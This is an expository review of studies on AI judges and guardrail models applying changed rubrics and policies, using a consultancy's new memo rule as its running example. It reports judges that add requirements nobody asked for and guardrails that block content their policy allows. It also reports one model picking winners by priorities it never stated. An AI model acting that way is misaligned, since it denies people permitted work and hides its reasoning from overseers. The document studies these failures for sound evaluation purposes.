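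A gain of 0.001 could mean that GPT-4 Turbo did not use the definitions, or that they added nothing to what it had already learned in training about terms like "coherence". The results by dataset suggest that the second explanation is at least partly right. On news summaries, with familiar criteria such as fluency, the full rubric raised the average correlation only from 0.369 to 0.376. On two collections of stories with less usual criteria, such as surprise, it rose from 0.262 to 0.318 and from 0.273 to 0.340. A model also can't learn a house rule on memos in advance, so the rubric's text should matter more there than these averages suggest.

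A one-sentence criterion can help a much stronger judge. In *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*, Lail and Markham (2026), who work for an evaluation company, tested this on RewardBench 2, where a judge scores four answers to a prompt and succeeds if the correct one gets the highest score. They wrote one criterion for each category of prompt before collecting any data. With its reasoning mode off, GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 71.7% to 74.7% when it was given these criteria. The gain came largely from math, which improved by 12.0 points, and safety, by 3.3. The math criterion was to check the logic, the steps and the final answer.

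The category closest to a page limit contains prompts with exact formatting constraints. For these prompts, the added sentence told the judge to check every explicit constraint, and accuracy went from 34.0% to 32.1%, a change within the noise. Accuracy was low partly because the judge often gave several answers the same score, and ties counted as errors. Using the criterion and averaging eight scores per answer raised accuracy to 48.8%.

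Written guidelines also help language models label text. *Repurposing Annotation Guidelines to Instruct LLM Annotators* (2025) reports that rewriting the guidelines for the model raised its F1 from 0.36 to 0.58. (F1 combines precision with the share of true cases found, on a scale from 0 to 1.) *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) confirms the benefit and finds that reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering, apply guidelines better than other models. Both teams revised the guidelines to make the model's labels better match known correct ones. The consultancy would have few known correct labels on the day it announced the new rule.

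### Reversing the requirement

The most direct test of whether a judge follows its rubric is to reverse the rubric. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues, 2026) ran this test on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by clinicians. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, decided whether an answer met one criterion at a time. For 1,000 conversations, another small model, Mistral-7B, rewrote the criterion to mean the opposite, while the answer stayed the same. The judge usually gave the same verdict on both versions, reversing it in only 16.8% of cases when the model Gemma had written the answers and 32.2% when Llama had.

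The researchers also kept the criterion fixed and had Mistral-7B write one answer meant to satisfy it and one meant to violate it. The judge's verdict reversed as expected in 37.7% of 493 pairs. This shows that the judge had trouble comparing an answer with a criterion even without a new requirement.

Even a perfect judge might not have reversed every verdict. For example, an answer that mentions no dose fails both "recommends a low dose" and "recommends a high dose". Bagaria and colleagues checked the pairs by hand, which reduces such cases but may not eliminate them. Such cases are unlikely to account for most of a failure rate above two-thirds.

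Bagaria and colleagues write that their findings do not reflect a limit of model capacity, but evidence from one 7-billion-parameter judge can't establish that. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on a similar task, with 2,458 human-labeled cases. Each judge read a long research report or the full record of a coding agent's work and decided whether it met one criterion. The measure is balanced accuracy, which averages a judge's accuracy on met criteria and its accuracy on unmet criteria, so guessing scores 50%.

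| Judge | Research reports | Coding records |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.6% | 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1% | 71.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% | 85.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7% | 86.5% |
| Human annotators (average) | 94.5% | 90.5% |

The best judges roughly matched individual human annotators. A newer small model did far better than an older one of nearly the same size, so parameter count is a poor guide to performance. The reversal results are probably much too pessimistic for a 2026 frontier model, although Peng and colleagues did not reverse any criteria. They also removed vague criteria from their test. In *RubricEval* (2026), which tested single criteria, GPT-4o and Claude 4.5 still struggled with the harder cases, though explicit reasoning improved accuracy.

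Peng and colleagues describe an error they call requirement expansion, which leads directly to false rejections. The judge adds a condition that the criterion doesn't contain, such as particular wording or an explanation nobody asked for. GPT-5.4 often did this with coding records, treating optional steps as compulsory. On research reports it was more lenient, while Claude Opus 4.7 was strict about facts and formatting. A judge that makes this error might reject a two-page memo for lacking a background chapter, even if the new rubric never mentions one and the judge has never seen the firm's old reports.

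Splitting the rubric into separate questions improves accuracy on long documents. When Peng and colleagues asked about four or five criteria in one call, every model they tested became less accurate on the coding records, often by more than ten points. On the shorter research reports, the effect was small and inconsistent.

### Renumbering the levels

A judge can understand each criterion and still be influenced by the numbers attached to it. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, tested this with rubrics whose levels kept their descriptions but swapped their numbers, so that "5 = excellent" became "1 = excellent". They converted each reversed score $s^r$ back to the usual direction,

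$$\tilde{s} = s_{\min} + s_{\max} - s^r,$$

which is $6 - s^r$ on a five-point scale. If a judge follows the descriptions, an excellent answer gets a 5 under the normal rubric and a 1 under the reversed one, which converts back to 5.

Judges also vary when they grade the same item twice, so the researchers repeated the normal rubric and calculated

$$\Delta = A_{\text{repeat}} - A_{\text{reversed}},$$

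where each $A$ is the share of items that received exactly the same score as in the first run. The first three columns of numbers below come from SummEval, a set of news summaries graded on a five-point scale. The last comes from MT-Bench, which uses ten points.

| Judge | Repeat agreement | Reversed agreement | $\Delta$, five points | $\Delta$, ten points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.901 | 0.652 | 0.249 | 0.272 |
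| Gemma 4 31B | 0.977 | 0.808 | 0.169 | 0.333 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.782 | 0.705 | 0.077 | 0.124 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.862 | 0.819 | 0.042 | 0.155 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.796 | 0.755 | 0.042 | 0.067 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.806 | 0.779 | 0.027 | 0.120 |

Gemma and GPT-5.4 have similar reversed agreement on SummEval, but Gemma almost always repeats its own scores when the scale is unchanged, so reversing the scale lowered its agreement four times as much. This deficit, $\Delta$, was positive in 34 of the 35 combinations of seven judges and five benchmarks, and exceeded 0.02 in 30. A larger model did not solve the problem, as the 122-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 had larger deficits than the 27-billion-parameter version on four of the five benchmarks.

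These figures show that the numbers influenced the judges, but the judges must still have mostly followed the new descriptions. All the judges in the table agreed with themselves on at least 65% of the SummEval items, whereas a judge that kept giving its old numbers after the reversal would agree with itself only on items it scored 3. Exact agreement is also a strict measure, because a difference of one point counts as much as a difference of four.

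The effect was usually larger for coherence and relevance than for consistency, which measures whether a summary's claims match the source article. Kim and colleagues suggest that judges are steadier when they can compare the text with something external, though they note exceptions. If so, a judge would probably be steadier when checking a page count than when deciding whether a text is "suitable for a busy client".

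Averaging the normal score and the converted reversed score improved agreement with human ratings in 13 of 14 tests, but required grading everything twice. A firm that writes a new rubric can avoid much of the problem without the extra grading by keeping high numbers for good work.

### Priorities the rubric leaves out

Suppose the new rubric requires a memo to be two pages long and include a cost estimate, but doesn't rank the two requirements. One memo is two pages long but has no estimate, and another has the estimate but is three pages long. A judge asked to pick the better memo has to decide which requirement matters more, and the firm may never learn which one it chose.

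Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, give a precise test for such cases. Let $x_k$ be positive if answer A is better on criterion $k$, negative if B is better, and zero if they are equal. Let $\mathcal{W}$ be the set of weightings that the rubric allows. The rubric supports A only if

$$\min_{w \in \mathcal{W}} w^{\top}x > 0,$$

meaning that A wins under every allowed weighting. For the two memos, $x = (+1, -1)$. Weights of 0.7 for length and 0.3 for the estimate give +0.4, and the opposite weights give −0.4. If the rubric allows both, it determines no winner.

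The researchers first told six open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters which of two answers was better on each of five criteria, so the models did not have to assess the answers themselves. They instructed the models to choose an answer only if it was better on at least one criterion and worse on none, and otherwise to report that the winner was undetermined. They also explicitly prohibited deciding by majority. None of the six judges made a mistake on the 2,855 pairs in which the criteria did not conflict. In the other 1,345 pairs, each answer was better on at least one criterion, but the judges still chose a winner in 8.9% (Mistral-Small-24B) to 81.1% (GLM-4-9B) of cases.

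Some of these choices depended on which answer came first. When the researchers swapped the labels A and B, the judges still chose the same answer in 577 cases. In all of them, that answer was better on more criteria, so the choice matched the majority rule that the prompt had prohibited.

Reasoning almost eliminated these violations. With reasoning switched on, three models, the smallest with 8 billion parameters, broke the rule in 2 of 9,720 judgments. The smaller models had more trouble reading real answers. On 200 conflicts shown in both orders, Qwen3-8B wrongly chose a winner 84 times, Qwen3.8-27B 31 times and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol never.

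GPT-6.1 Sol, a frontier model, had applied the stated rule without error, but when the researchers left the priorities unspecified, it often supplied its own. It chose a winner in 176 of the same 400 presentations, although its own assessment showed a conflict between the criteria in all 176. In 119 of those, it didn't state the priority it had used. The output format changed along with the instruction, so the missing rule may not explain the whole difference.

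Even with a stated rule, a judge can disagree with people when the criteria require judgment. On 23 pairs of open-ended answers, four people agreed exactly on how helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness conflicted. Given the explicit rule, GPT-6.1 Sol still chose a winner in 16 of 45 valid presentations. In all 16, it applied the rule correctly to its own ratings of the criteria, which showed no conflict.

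Other evidence suggests that judges can blur criteria together. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) tested how well four models' ratings of answer pairs on five criteria predicted their overall verdicts. The ratings left 26.2% of the variation in the verdicts unexplained for GPT-4o mini and 44.6% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. For DeepSeek-R1-32B, they left 70.8% unexplained with reasoning and close to 90% without it.

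Part of that variation may be legitimate, because the prompt told the judges to consider how much each criterion matters in the domain, and a fixed formula can't capture weights that change from question to question. The ratings on different criteria also rose and fell almost together, with correlations often above 0.93, as if the judges had formed one general impression and used it to rate all five criteria. If the consultancy's judge does this, its brevity rating may reflect its general impression of a document more than the document's length. A safer rubric would state the priority outright, for example that any document over two pages fails regardless of its other merits.

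### Old examples left in the prompt

Many prompts contain graded examples as well as a rubric. *Can Many-Shot In-Context Learning Help LLMs as Evaluators?* (2024) found that large numbers of examples made GPT-4o's evaluations better and more consistent. But if the firm changes the rubric to require two-page reports and forgets to update the examples, the prompt will still contain ten-page reports marked "accept".

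Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, created this conflict in a closely related task, labeling political texts by written definitions. They swapped the definitions of two labels, such as "protest" and "rally", and gave the model 8 to 20 similar texts as labeled examples. The examples kept their old labels in one version and had labels matching the new definitions in the other. The first two columns of numbers show F1 measured against the new definitions, and the last shows the result without any swap.

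| Texts and model | Old labels on examples | Updated labels | No swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party platforms, Mistral-7B | 0.415 | 0.529 | 0.551 |
| Party platforms, Llama-3.3-70B | 0.433 | 0.563 | 0.570 |
| Protest reports, Mistral-7B | 0.221 | 0.567 | 0.677 |
| Protest reports, Llama-3.3-70B | 0.279 | 0.597 | 0.639 |
| Political violence, Mistral-7B | 0.370 | 0.739 | 0.774 |
| Political violence, Llama-3.3-70B | 0.392 | 0.793 | 0.806 |

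Updating the examples recovered most of the loss, and the model with ten times as many parameters was only slightly less affected by outdated ones. The swap changed only two labels in each collection, so texts with other labels limited the drop in scores. When the researchers gave every definition a different label, Mistral's F1 was between 0.021 and 0.025 with old examples and between 0.485 and 0.704 with updated ones.

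Even with the examples removed, Mistral followed the new definitions for only 3% to 13% of texts and kept to the original labels for 21% to 56%. This is a harder test than the memo rule because the ordinary meaning of "rally" contradicts its new definition, while the ordinary meaning of "accept" has nothing to do with ten-page reports.

The examples seem to work largely as a small labeled dataset. On two of the three collections, copying the most common label among the retrieved examples achieved 74% to 93% of the improvement that Mistral gained from them. A prompted judge that depends this heavily on its examples has much the same weakness as a trained classifier, though the firm can replace the examples without retraining.

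The form of the answer also affects how often models follow an instruction that earlier replies contradict. Camassa and Shiller (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*, gave 13 models an instruction, followed by up to 50 earlier replies that the researchers had written to violate it. When the required reply was a fixed word or phrase, the models followed the instruction only 27% of the time on average, from 1% for Qwen3 235B to 99% for Llama 3.3 70B. After three contrary replies, only six models still followed it more than half the time. In tasks with longer, varied replies, such as translating or writing code, the average was 43%.

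To find out why, the researchers tested three models on two further tasks. In one, the models classified each question as science or humanities, which requires reading the question but produces a one-word reply. They were led astray about as easily as with fixed phrases. In the other, they wrote a few sentences on a set topic unrelated to the question, and were much harder to lead astray. Varied output therefore seems to protect a model more than attention to the input does, so a gate that replies only "accept" or "reject" may be especially vulnerable.

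Reasoning helped here too. With fixed replies, it raised GPT-5.2's rate of following the instruction from 17% to 64% and Hermes-4 70B's from 2% to 68%. But Hermes sometimes reached the correct reply in its reasoning and then gave the wrong one. The rates would probably differ for a grading prompt, where the old examples contain both verdicts and don't all favor the same answer.

The mix of verdicts in a judge's graded examples can itself affect the judge. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, had Llama-3.1-8B compare answers about videos with reference answers. They used the same 200 answers throughout and changed only the judge's four graded examples. Human graders considered 113 of the answers acceptable.

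| "Accept" among four examples | Answers accepted | False rejections (of 113) | False acceptances (of 87) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.0% | 30 | 33 |
| 2 (first set) | 55.5% | 42 | 40 |
| 2 (second set) | 55.0% | 36 | 33 |
| 3 | 86.0% | 7 | 66 |

Three accepted examples made the judge far too lenient, but three rejected examples did not make it too strict. A second set of videos showed the same pattern. The lenient result comes from one set of examples, which also had a different mix of question types. Results with a single example pointed in the same direction, so the verdicts probably explain at least part of the leniency. The table also shows that a judge can make many errors even when its acceptance rate is close to the human one. In the first three rows, the judge falsely rejected 27% to 37% of acceptable answers, but it falsely accepted almost exactly as many answers as it falsely rejected.

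The consultancy could clean up its prompt by relabeling the old ten-page reports as "reject." The examples would then agree with the new rule but might include hardly any acceptances. A ratio of three rejections to one acceptance did no harm in this experiment, but Ahmad and colleagues did not test a more extreme one.

The firm could also drop the examples. When Lail and Markham gave a judge one scored example, accuracy rose by one to two points, and an example from an unrelated category worked as well as one from the same category. The benefit disappeared once they averaged eight scores per answer. For a capable judge with a clear rubric, the risk of using outdated examples may therefore outweigh the benefit.

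### Small changes in wording

Even with current examples, changing a few words in a prompt can shift verdicts that the change wasn't meant to affect. Peng and colleagues compared their default prompt with a strict version, which required each criterion to be explicitly and completely satisfied, and a flexible one, which allowed equivalent wording. On coding records, the strict version raised Qwen3.5-27B's balanced accuracy by 11.8 points but lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2. They conclude that weaker models are more sensitive to wording, but Kimi was the strongest of the six models in this comparison.

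Absolute terms in a rubric can make some judges stricter than human raters and others more lenient. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that one judge seldom gave the top factuality level, worded as "entirely accurate", although human raters often did. Another judge gave it to 70 of 117 answers, while people gave it to 50 of 120. A single correction for such wording therefore won't suit every judge.

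*Prompt-Level Drift as an Operational Monitoring Problem* reports an extreme case in which ChatGPT graded the same eight saved outputs with three versions of a judge prompt, and the average score went from 0 to 8 to 10 out of 10. Eight outputs are too few to estimate how often such shifts occur. The study recommends fixing the version of both the prompt and the judge, and never pooling scores from different versions.

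*When Rubrics Backfire* reports that natural-looking rubric edits can reduce a judge's accuracy in the target domain by up to 27.9% without lowering its benchmark performance. So after adding the two-page rule, the consultancy would need to check the judge's verdicts on its own memos, including their figures and recommendations, which the rule doesn't mention.

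## Tests in which the rules change and the content does not

If the consultancy's judge does worse after the switch to memos, its error rate alone won't show why. The judge may misapply the new rule, or it may be bad at grading short documents under any rule. Grading the same document under both rules separates the two explanations. Such a test needs items for which

$$s(x, r_{\text{old}}) \neq s(x, r_{\text{new}}).$$

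The item $x$ is the same under both rules, so the correct verdict changes only because the rule does. A judge that ignores the rule gives the same verdict both times and is wrong once, however well it recognizes good writing.

Bagaria and colleagues used this design when they reversed medical criteria, but they tested only one small judge, and the reversals were artificial. Content moderation offers more realistic cases because platforms apply different rules to the same material. For example, a medical site may allow a photograph that a children's site has to block. The evaluators in these tests are guardrails, which screen what users upload or what a chatbot writes. A guardrail makes a false rejection when it blocks something the current policy allows.

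### Verdicts computed from rules

*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduced PolicyShiftBench, a benchmark of 2,000 test items made from 265 images and 28 policies. An image appears in 7.55 items on average, each time with different policies, and 262 of the 265 images should pass in some items and be blocked in others.

No one labeled these items by looking at an image and deciding whether it was acceptable. Instead, three vision-language models (language models that also take images) answered factual questions about each image, such as whether it shows a clear face, a license plate or a bank card. A majority vote settled disagreements. Each policy exists both as a written description and as a logical rule over these facts, and a program applies the rule:

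$$z_{c,p}(x) = f_{c,p}\big(A_c(x)\big).$$

Here $A_c(x)$ lists the facts about image $x$ for risk category $c$, $f_{c,p}$ is the rule for policy $p$, and $z=1$ means "block". Three of the benchmark's privacy policies would give these verdicts on three invented images:

| Policy | Bank card | Selfie | Parked car with readable plate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media sharing | block | pass | pass |
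| Street view | block | block | block |
| Identity verification | pass | block | block |

The identity verification policy describes a banking service that accepts only identity documents and bank cards, so it blocks everything else.

Each test prompt contains seven policies, one for each risk category, and the correct verdict is "block" if any of them blocks the image. The researchers favored images for which changing one policy reverses the verdict. Anyone can trace such a reversal to a particular line of a rule.

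The labels can still be wrong if the facts behind them are wrong. All three models agreed on 97.5% of the facts, but they could have made the same mistakes. People who judged the items without seeing the labels agreed with the labels 88% of the time on one half of the benchmark and 90% on the other, so a score somewhat below 100% does not necessarily mean that a model ignored the policy.

### Scoring pairs instead of items

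The benchmark's main measure, the Policy Shift Score (PSS), gives credit only for handling both sides of a reversal. It groups all items that have the same image and the same risk category. Within each group $g$, it takes the set $D_g$ of all pairs of items whose correct verdicts differ. The group's score $S_g$ is the share of those pairs in which the model gives the correct verdict on both items:

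$$S_g = \frac{\text{number of pairs in } D_g \text{ with both verdicts correct}}{\text{number of pairs in } D_g}.$$

PSS is the average over the $n$ groups that contain at least one such pair:

$$\text{PSS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{g=1}^{n} S_g.$$

Suppose three policies allow an image and a fourth blocks it. Pairing the fourth with each of the others makes three pairs. A model that always allows the image is right on 75% of the items, but its group score is zero because it is wrong under the fourth policy, which is in every pair.

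F1 can hide this failure. In each half of the benchmark, 500 items call for "block" and 500 for "pass". A model that blocks everything finds all the items it should block, with a precision of 50%, so its F1 is

$$\frac{2 \times 0.5 \times 1}{0.5 + 1} = 0.67.$$

Its PSS is zero. Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a small open model, comes close to this extreme, with an F1 of 65.9 and a PSS of 2.0 on the first half. (Both scores are on a scale from 0 to 100.)

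Tossing a coin for each item would give a PSS of about 25, since both tosses in a pair are right a quarter of the time. Several well-known models score far below that, which means they mostly give the same verdict under both policies. In the table, "training policies" are the 16 policies that the researchers used to train their own model, PolicyShiftGuard. The 12 held-out policies were new to it.

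| Model | Average F1 | Average PSS | PSS, training policies | PSS, held-out policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 19.6 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 59.2 | 3.2 | 4.2 | 2.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20.6 | 4.8 | 9.5 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.8 | 18.8 | 25.7 | 11.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8 | 45.5 | 42.7 | 48.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 70.6 | 50.6 | 45.4 | 55.9 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-3B | 66.7 | 64.8 | 79.0 | 50.5 |
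| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 76.9 | 72.1 | 73.8 | 70.4 |

GuardReasoner, a specialized guardrail, has a higher F1 than GPT-5.4 but hardly ever changes its verdict correctly when the policy changes. A firm choosing between them by F1 would pick the one that is worse at following new rules. The newest models tested were GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, and later frontier models may do considerably better.

Because both verdicts are equally common, accuracy and F1 together determine a model's two error rates, provided it gave a usable answer to every item. These rates show whether the model errs by blocking or by passing, which PSS does not. On the training policies, GuardReasoner blocked about 80% of the images it should have passed. Llama Guard 4 blocked about 16% of such images but passed about 80% of those it should have blocked. Both models are insensitive to the policy, but GuardReasoner mostly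 blocks and Llama Guard 4 mostly passes.

Written reasoning raised the PSS of an untuned Qwen3.5-35B-A3B from 18.6 to 29.8, but it also increased the time per image from about 0.1 to 13 seconds, which is too slow for many upload filters.

### Training on boundary pairs

PolicyShiftGuard is Qwen2.5-VL fine-tuned in two stages. In the first, the model learns from 3,000 examples to read seven policies and give a short verdict. The researchers shuffle the order and the labels of the policies so the model can't rely on a policy's position in the prompt.

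The second stage uses 1,908 boundary pairs. Both prompts in a pair contain the same image, but under the policies in $q^{+}$ the correct verdict is "block" and under those in $q^{-}$ it is "pass". Besides the usual loss for each answer, training minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}} = \max\Big(0,\; m - \big[s_\theta(\text{block} \mid q^{+}) - s_\theta(\text{block} \mid q^{-})\big]\Big),$$

where $s_\theta$ is the model's score for answering "block" and $m$ is the margin by which the two scores should differ. With a margin of 1 and scores of 2.0 and 1.8, for example, the loss is 0.8. Raising both scores equally changes nothing. A model that ignores the policy gives both prompts the same score and always incurs the full loss $m$. Training a judge on a single rubric provides no such pressure.

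The pair loss mattered more than the additional data. When the researchers trained the 7B model on the same boundary prompts without the pair loss, its average F1 was 59.2 instead of 76.9. This was lower than the 72.9 it had after the first stage, so training on contrasting examples does not always teach a model to use the contrast.

The second stage raised the 7B model's PSS on held-out policies from 57.5 to 70.4 but lowered it on the training policies from 83.1 to 73.8. Shuffling in the first stage had reduced the held-out score by 9.7 points, so most of the later gain only made up for that loss. The 3B model's PSS on held-out policies fell from 52.2 to 50.5. The researchers repeated the evaluations but not the training, so another training run might give somewhat different results.

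*CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) describes a method with a similar aim for text, Contradictory Example Training, which is meant to teach a model to interpret policies instead of memorizing them. The paper's 9-billion-parameter model was at least as accurate as frontier models of the time in seven areas of harm.

### A rule that reverses the training policies

PolicyShiftGuard-7B's accuracy fell from 86.3% on the training policies to 69.9% on held-out ones, and the 3B version's fell from 86.6% to 61.1%. The held-out policies are not harder in general, since Gemini 3 Flash did better on them (78.3%) than on the training policies (70.1%). The error rates implied by accuracy and F1 on the held-out policies show that PolicyShiftGuard-7B and Gemini both let through a little under 40% of the images they should have blocked, but PolicyShiftGuard-7B falsely rejected about 21% of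 the acceptable ones and Gemini about 6%.

Much of PolicyShiftGuard-7B's fall in accuracy comes from the identity verification policy, the only held-out policy on privacy. The privacy policies in the first training stage block bank cards, and one of them allows selfies. The new policy allows bank cards and blocks selfies. PolicyShiftGuard-7B was right on 90.6% of the privacy items under the training policies but only 15.3% under the new one, where Gemini was right on 92.0%.

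Qwen3.5-2B, which accepted nearly every item in this half of the benchmark, got none of the 150 new privacy items right. The correct verdict for all of them was therefore evidently "block", and PolicyShiftGuard's mistakes were false acceptances of ordinary photographs that the bank's policy excludes. These mistakes don't affect its PSS of 70.4, because items that all have the same correct verdict form no pairs. A model can thus have a high PSS on new policies and still fail almost completely on one of them.

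### A policy that allows everything

SafeEditBench measures false rejections more directly because one of its policies permits every image. In *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*, Piao, Yan and colleagues (2026) took about 60 unsafe images and had an image editor remove only the harmful part of each, for example by turning a weapon into a camera. People then labeled the original and edited images under five policies, from L1, which allows everything, to L5, which prohibits even a kiss. Under L1, any image that a model doesn't pass is a false rejection, unless the model's answer was unusable.

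| Model | Wrong on L1 (all images allowed) | F1 under L5 (strictest) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, untuned | 52.5% | 70.3 |
| Same model, supervised fine-tuning on L5 | 59.3% | 84.4 |
| Same model, reinforcement learning on L5 | 57.6% | 72.9 |
| Same model, supervised fine-tuning on L1 | 0% | 0 |
| QwenGuard-7B | 83.9% | 52.3 |
| Llama Guard | 0% | 0 |

The untuned model already rejected about half the images under L1, a policy that prohibits none of them. Fine-tuning on the strictest policy raised that rate by seven percentage points, so most of the fine-tuned model's false rejections came from a standard it had before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on L1, the model called every image safe under every policy. Llama Guard's perfect result on L1 is no better evidence that it followed the policy, since it also found no violations under L5.

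QwenGuard's figure may partly reflect answers in the wrong format, because fine-tuning had weakened its ability to follow instructions. With so few images, a difference of a few points could also be chance.

### An editable library of precedents

Another way to handle a policy change is to keep the standard outside the model, in a collection of labeled cases that people can edit. In *Case as Judge*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with a system called CaseLaw at Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company. Their dataset, MFO-RedNotes, contains 50,000 public posts that expert moderators rated as Safe, Low-risk, Mid-risk or High-risk for stirring up hostility between men and women.

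The researchers then added exemptions for four kinds of content: personal sadness without hostility (such as missing a former partner), constructive views of relations between men and women, general legal information, and factual discussion of one individual. The exemptions lowered the risk level of 10,000 posts (20%), although their content stayed the same. An evaluator that still applies the old standard will therefore rate these posts too severely.

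CaseLaw classifies a post in five steps:

1. A model called NoteCap turns the post, including text in images and speech in videos, into a structured record. The record contains the passages most relevant to risk, the main claim, the topic and subtopic, and the type of expression.
2. A second model converts the record into a list of numbers, its embedding, so that posts with similar meanings get similar embeddings.
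3. The system retrieves the 16 most similar cases from a library of 40,000.
4. Each retrieved case votes for its own label, but only if it is similar enough to the post.
5. The label with the most votes wins. Average similarity breaks ties, and if no case qualifies to vote, a person reviews the post.

The cases that may vote on post $x$ are

$$\mathcal{V}(x) = \big\{c_i \in \mathcal{N}_{16}(x) : \cos(z_x, z_i) \geq \tau_i\big\},$$

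where $\mathcal{N}_{16}(x)$ is the set of retrieved cases, $z_x$ and $z_i$ are the embeddings of the post and the case, and the cosine measures their similarity. Each case has its own threshold $\tau_i$. A case whose risk is only implicit gets a higher one, so that it votes only on very similar posts and causes fewer false rejections.

When the policy changes, moderators search the library for affected cases and relabel them. Neither model changes, so a given post still retrieves the same cases. Suppose 11 cases qualify to vote on a post about a painful breakup. Seven are labeled Mid-risk and 4 Safe, so the post is rated Mid-risk. If moderators relabel 5 of the 7 as Safe under the exemption for personal sadness, the vote becomes 9 to 2 and the post is rated Safe.

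### Which systems received the new labels

CaseLaw lost little accuracy after the revision, while the alternatives lost much more. The table gives precision and recall averaged over the four risk levels, weighted equally. Recall is the share of posts at a given level that the system identified.

| System | Precision / recall before | Precision / recall after | Revised labels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy in the prompt, no examples | 49.8 / 49.8 | 45.9 / 46.1 | uses no labeled cases |
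| Language model with retrieved examples | 64.9 / 64.9 | 54.1 / 53.8 | no |
| Fine-tuned language model | 77.2 / 76.6 | 65.1 / 65.6 | no retraining reported |
| Class-RAG | 79.5 / 78.6 | 66.0 / 66.1 | unclear |
| CaseLaw | 84.6 / 83.9 | 82.9 / 82.8 | yes |

The last column explains much of the difference. CaseLaw's library received the revised labels, but the second system kept its old examples. This is the same mistake as leaving outdated examples in a judge's prompt. The study doesn't report any retraining of the fine-tuned model after the revision, and a loss of 11 to 12 points is plausible for a model whose verdicts stayed the same while a fifth of the correct answers changed. Class-RAG combines a fine-tuned classifier with an editable library, but the study doesn't report whether anyone edited it.

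CaseLaw led the fine-tuned model by about 7 points under the original policy and by about 17 after the revision. Roughly 10 points of the final lead therefore appeared when CaseLaw had current labels and the fine-tuned model apparently did not. Lu and colleagues credit CaseLaw's design for its performance after the change. The experiment shows that relabeling cases can update an evaluator without training, but the design's advantage over retraining remains unknown. Measuring it would require retraining the fine-tuned model on the same revised labels.

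Errors from keeping the old standard are clearest in posts that are Safe under the current policy. The table shows how many of these posts each system failed to rate Safe.

| System | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Policy in the prompt, no examples | 45.5% | 44.7% |
| Language model with retrieved examples | 27.8% | 37.9% |
| Fine-tuned language model | 15.0% | 32.5% |
| Class-RAG | 14.7% | 30.7% |
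| CaseLaw | 11.7% | 12.0% |

If any rating above Safe counts as a rejection, the fine-tuned model's false rejection rate more than doubled. The rate barely changed for the system that only had the policy in its prompt, but that system was already wrong on nearly half of the Safe posts. The figures for CaseLaw also include any Safe posts it sent to a person for review.

A small firm would have trouble copying CaseLaw. The average F1 over the four levels was 83.8 with 40,000 cases, 72.3 with 5,000 and 64.0 with 1,000. An unbalanced library also did worse. When the most common label had eight times as many cases as the rarest, recall for the worst-performing label fell from 76.6% to 51.4%. The consultancy's library would start with thousands of long reports, all of which now belong under "reject", and hardly any accepted memos. If the system's thresholds worked well, it would at least send a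 memo unlike any stored report to an editor instead of rejecting it automatically.

### Text guardrails that read a policy

Guardrails that take a written policy along with the text need neither a case library nor retraining, as long as they apply that policy. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes two open models trained for this purpose. In an internal test, each prompt contained several policies, and a model got credit only if it labeled the text correctly under all of them. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard model got 46.3% of the texts right, compared with 32.5% for the model it was fine-tuned from and 43.2% for the much larger GPT-5-thinking. Fine-tuning can therefore make a model better at applying policies, though the fine-tuned model still made at least one error on more than half of the texts.

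In an independent test, *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026), the models had much more trouble when rules interacted. The test has three policies for each of 1,000 conversations between a user and a chatbot. The first contains about 16 independent rules. The second adds exceptions and conditions to them, and the third states similar rules in the terms of an invented framework, so that a model can't rely on what safety policies usually prohibit. The guardrail has to list exactly the rules that the conversation violates, typically about six.

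| Model and method | Independent rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, whole policy | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |

These percentages are lower than they would be for a verdict of "block" or "pass", because one wrong rule makes the whole list wrong. The last two rows compare two methods on the same model. Asking about one rule at a time and supplying the related exceptions raised its success rate on the second kind of policy from 2.0% to 42.3%. The model evidently could apply most of the rules but could not work out how the rules in a long list affected one another. Models also often applied an exception because one phrase in the conversation resembled it, although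 the rest of the context ruled it out. A memo rule with several exceptions could cause the same errors.

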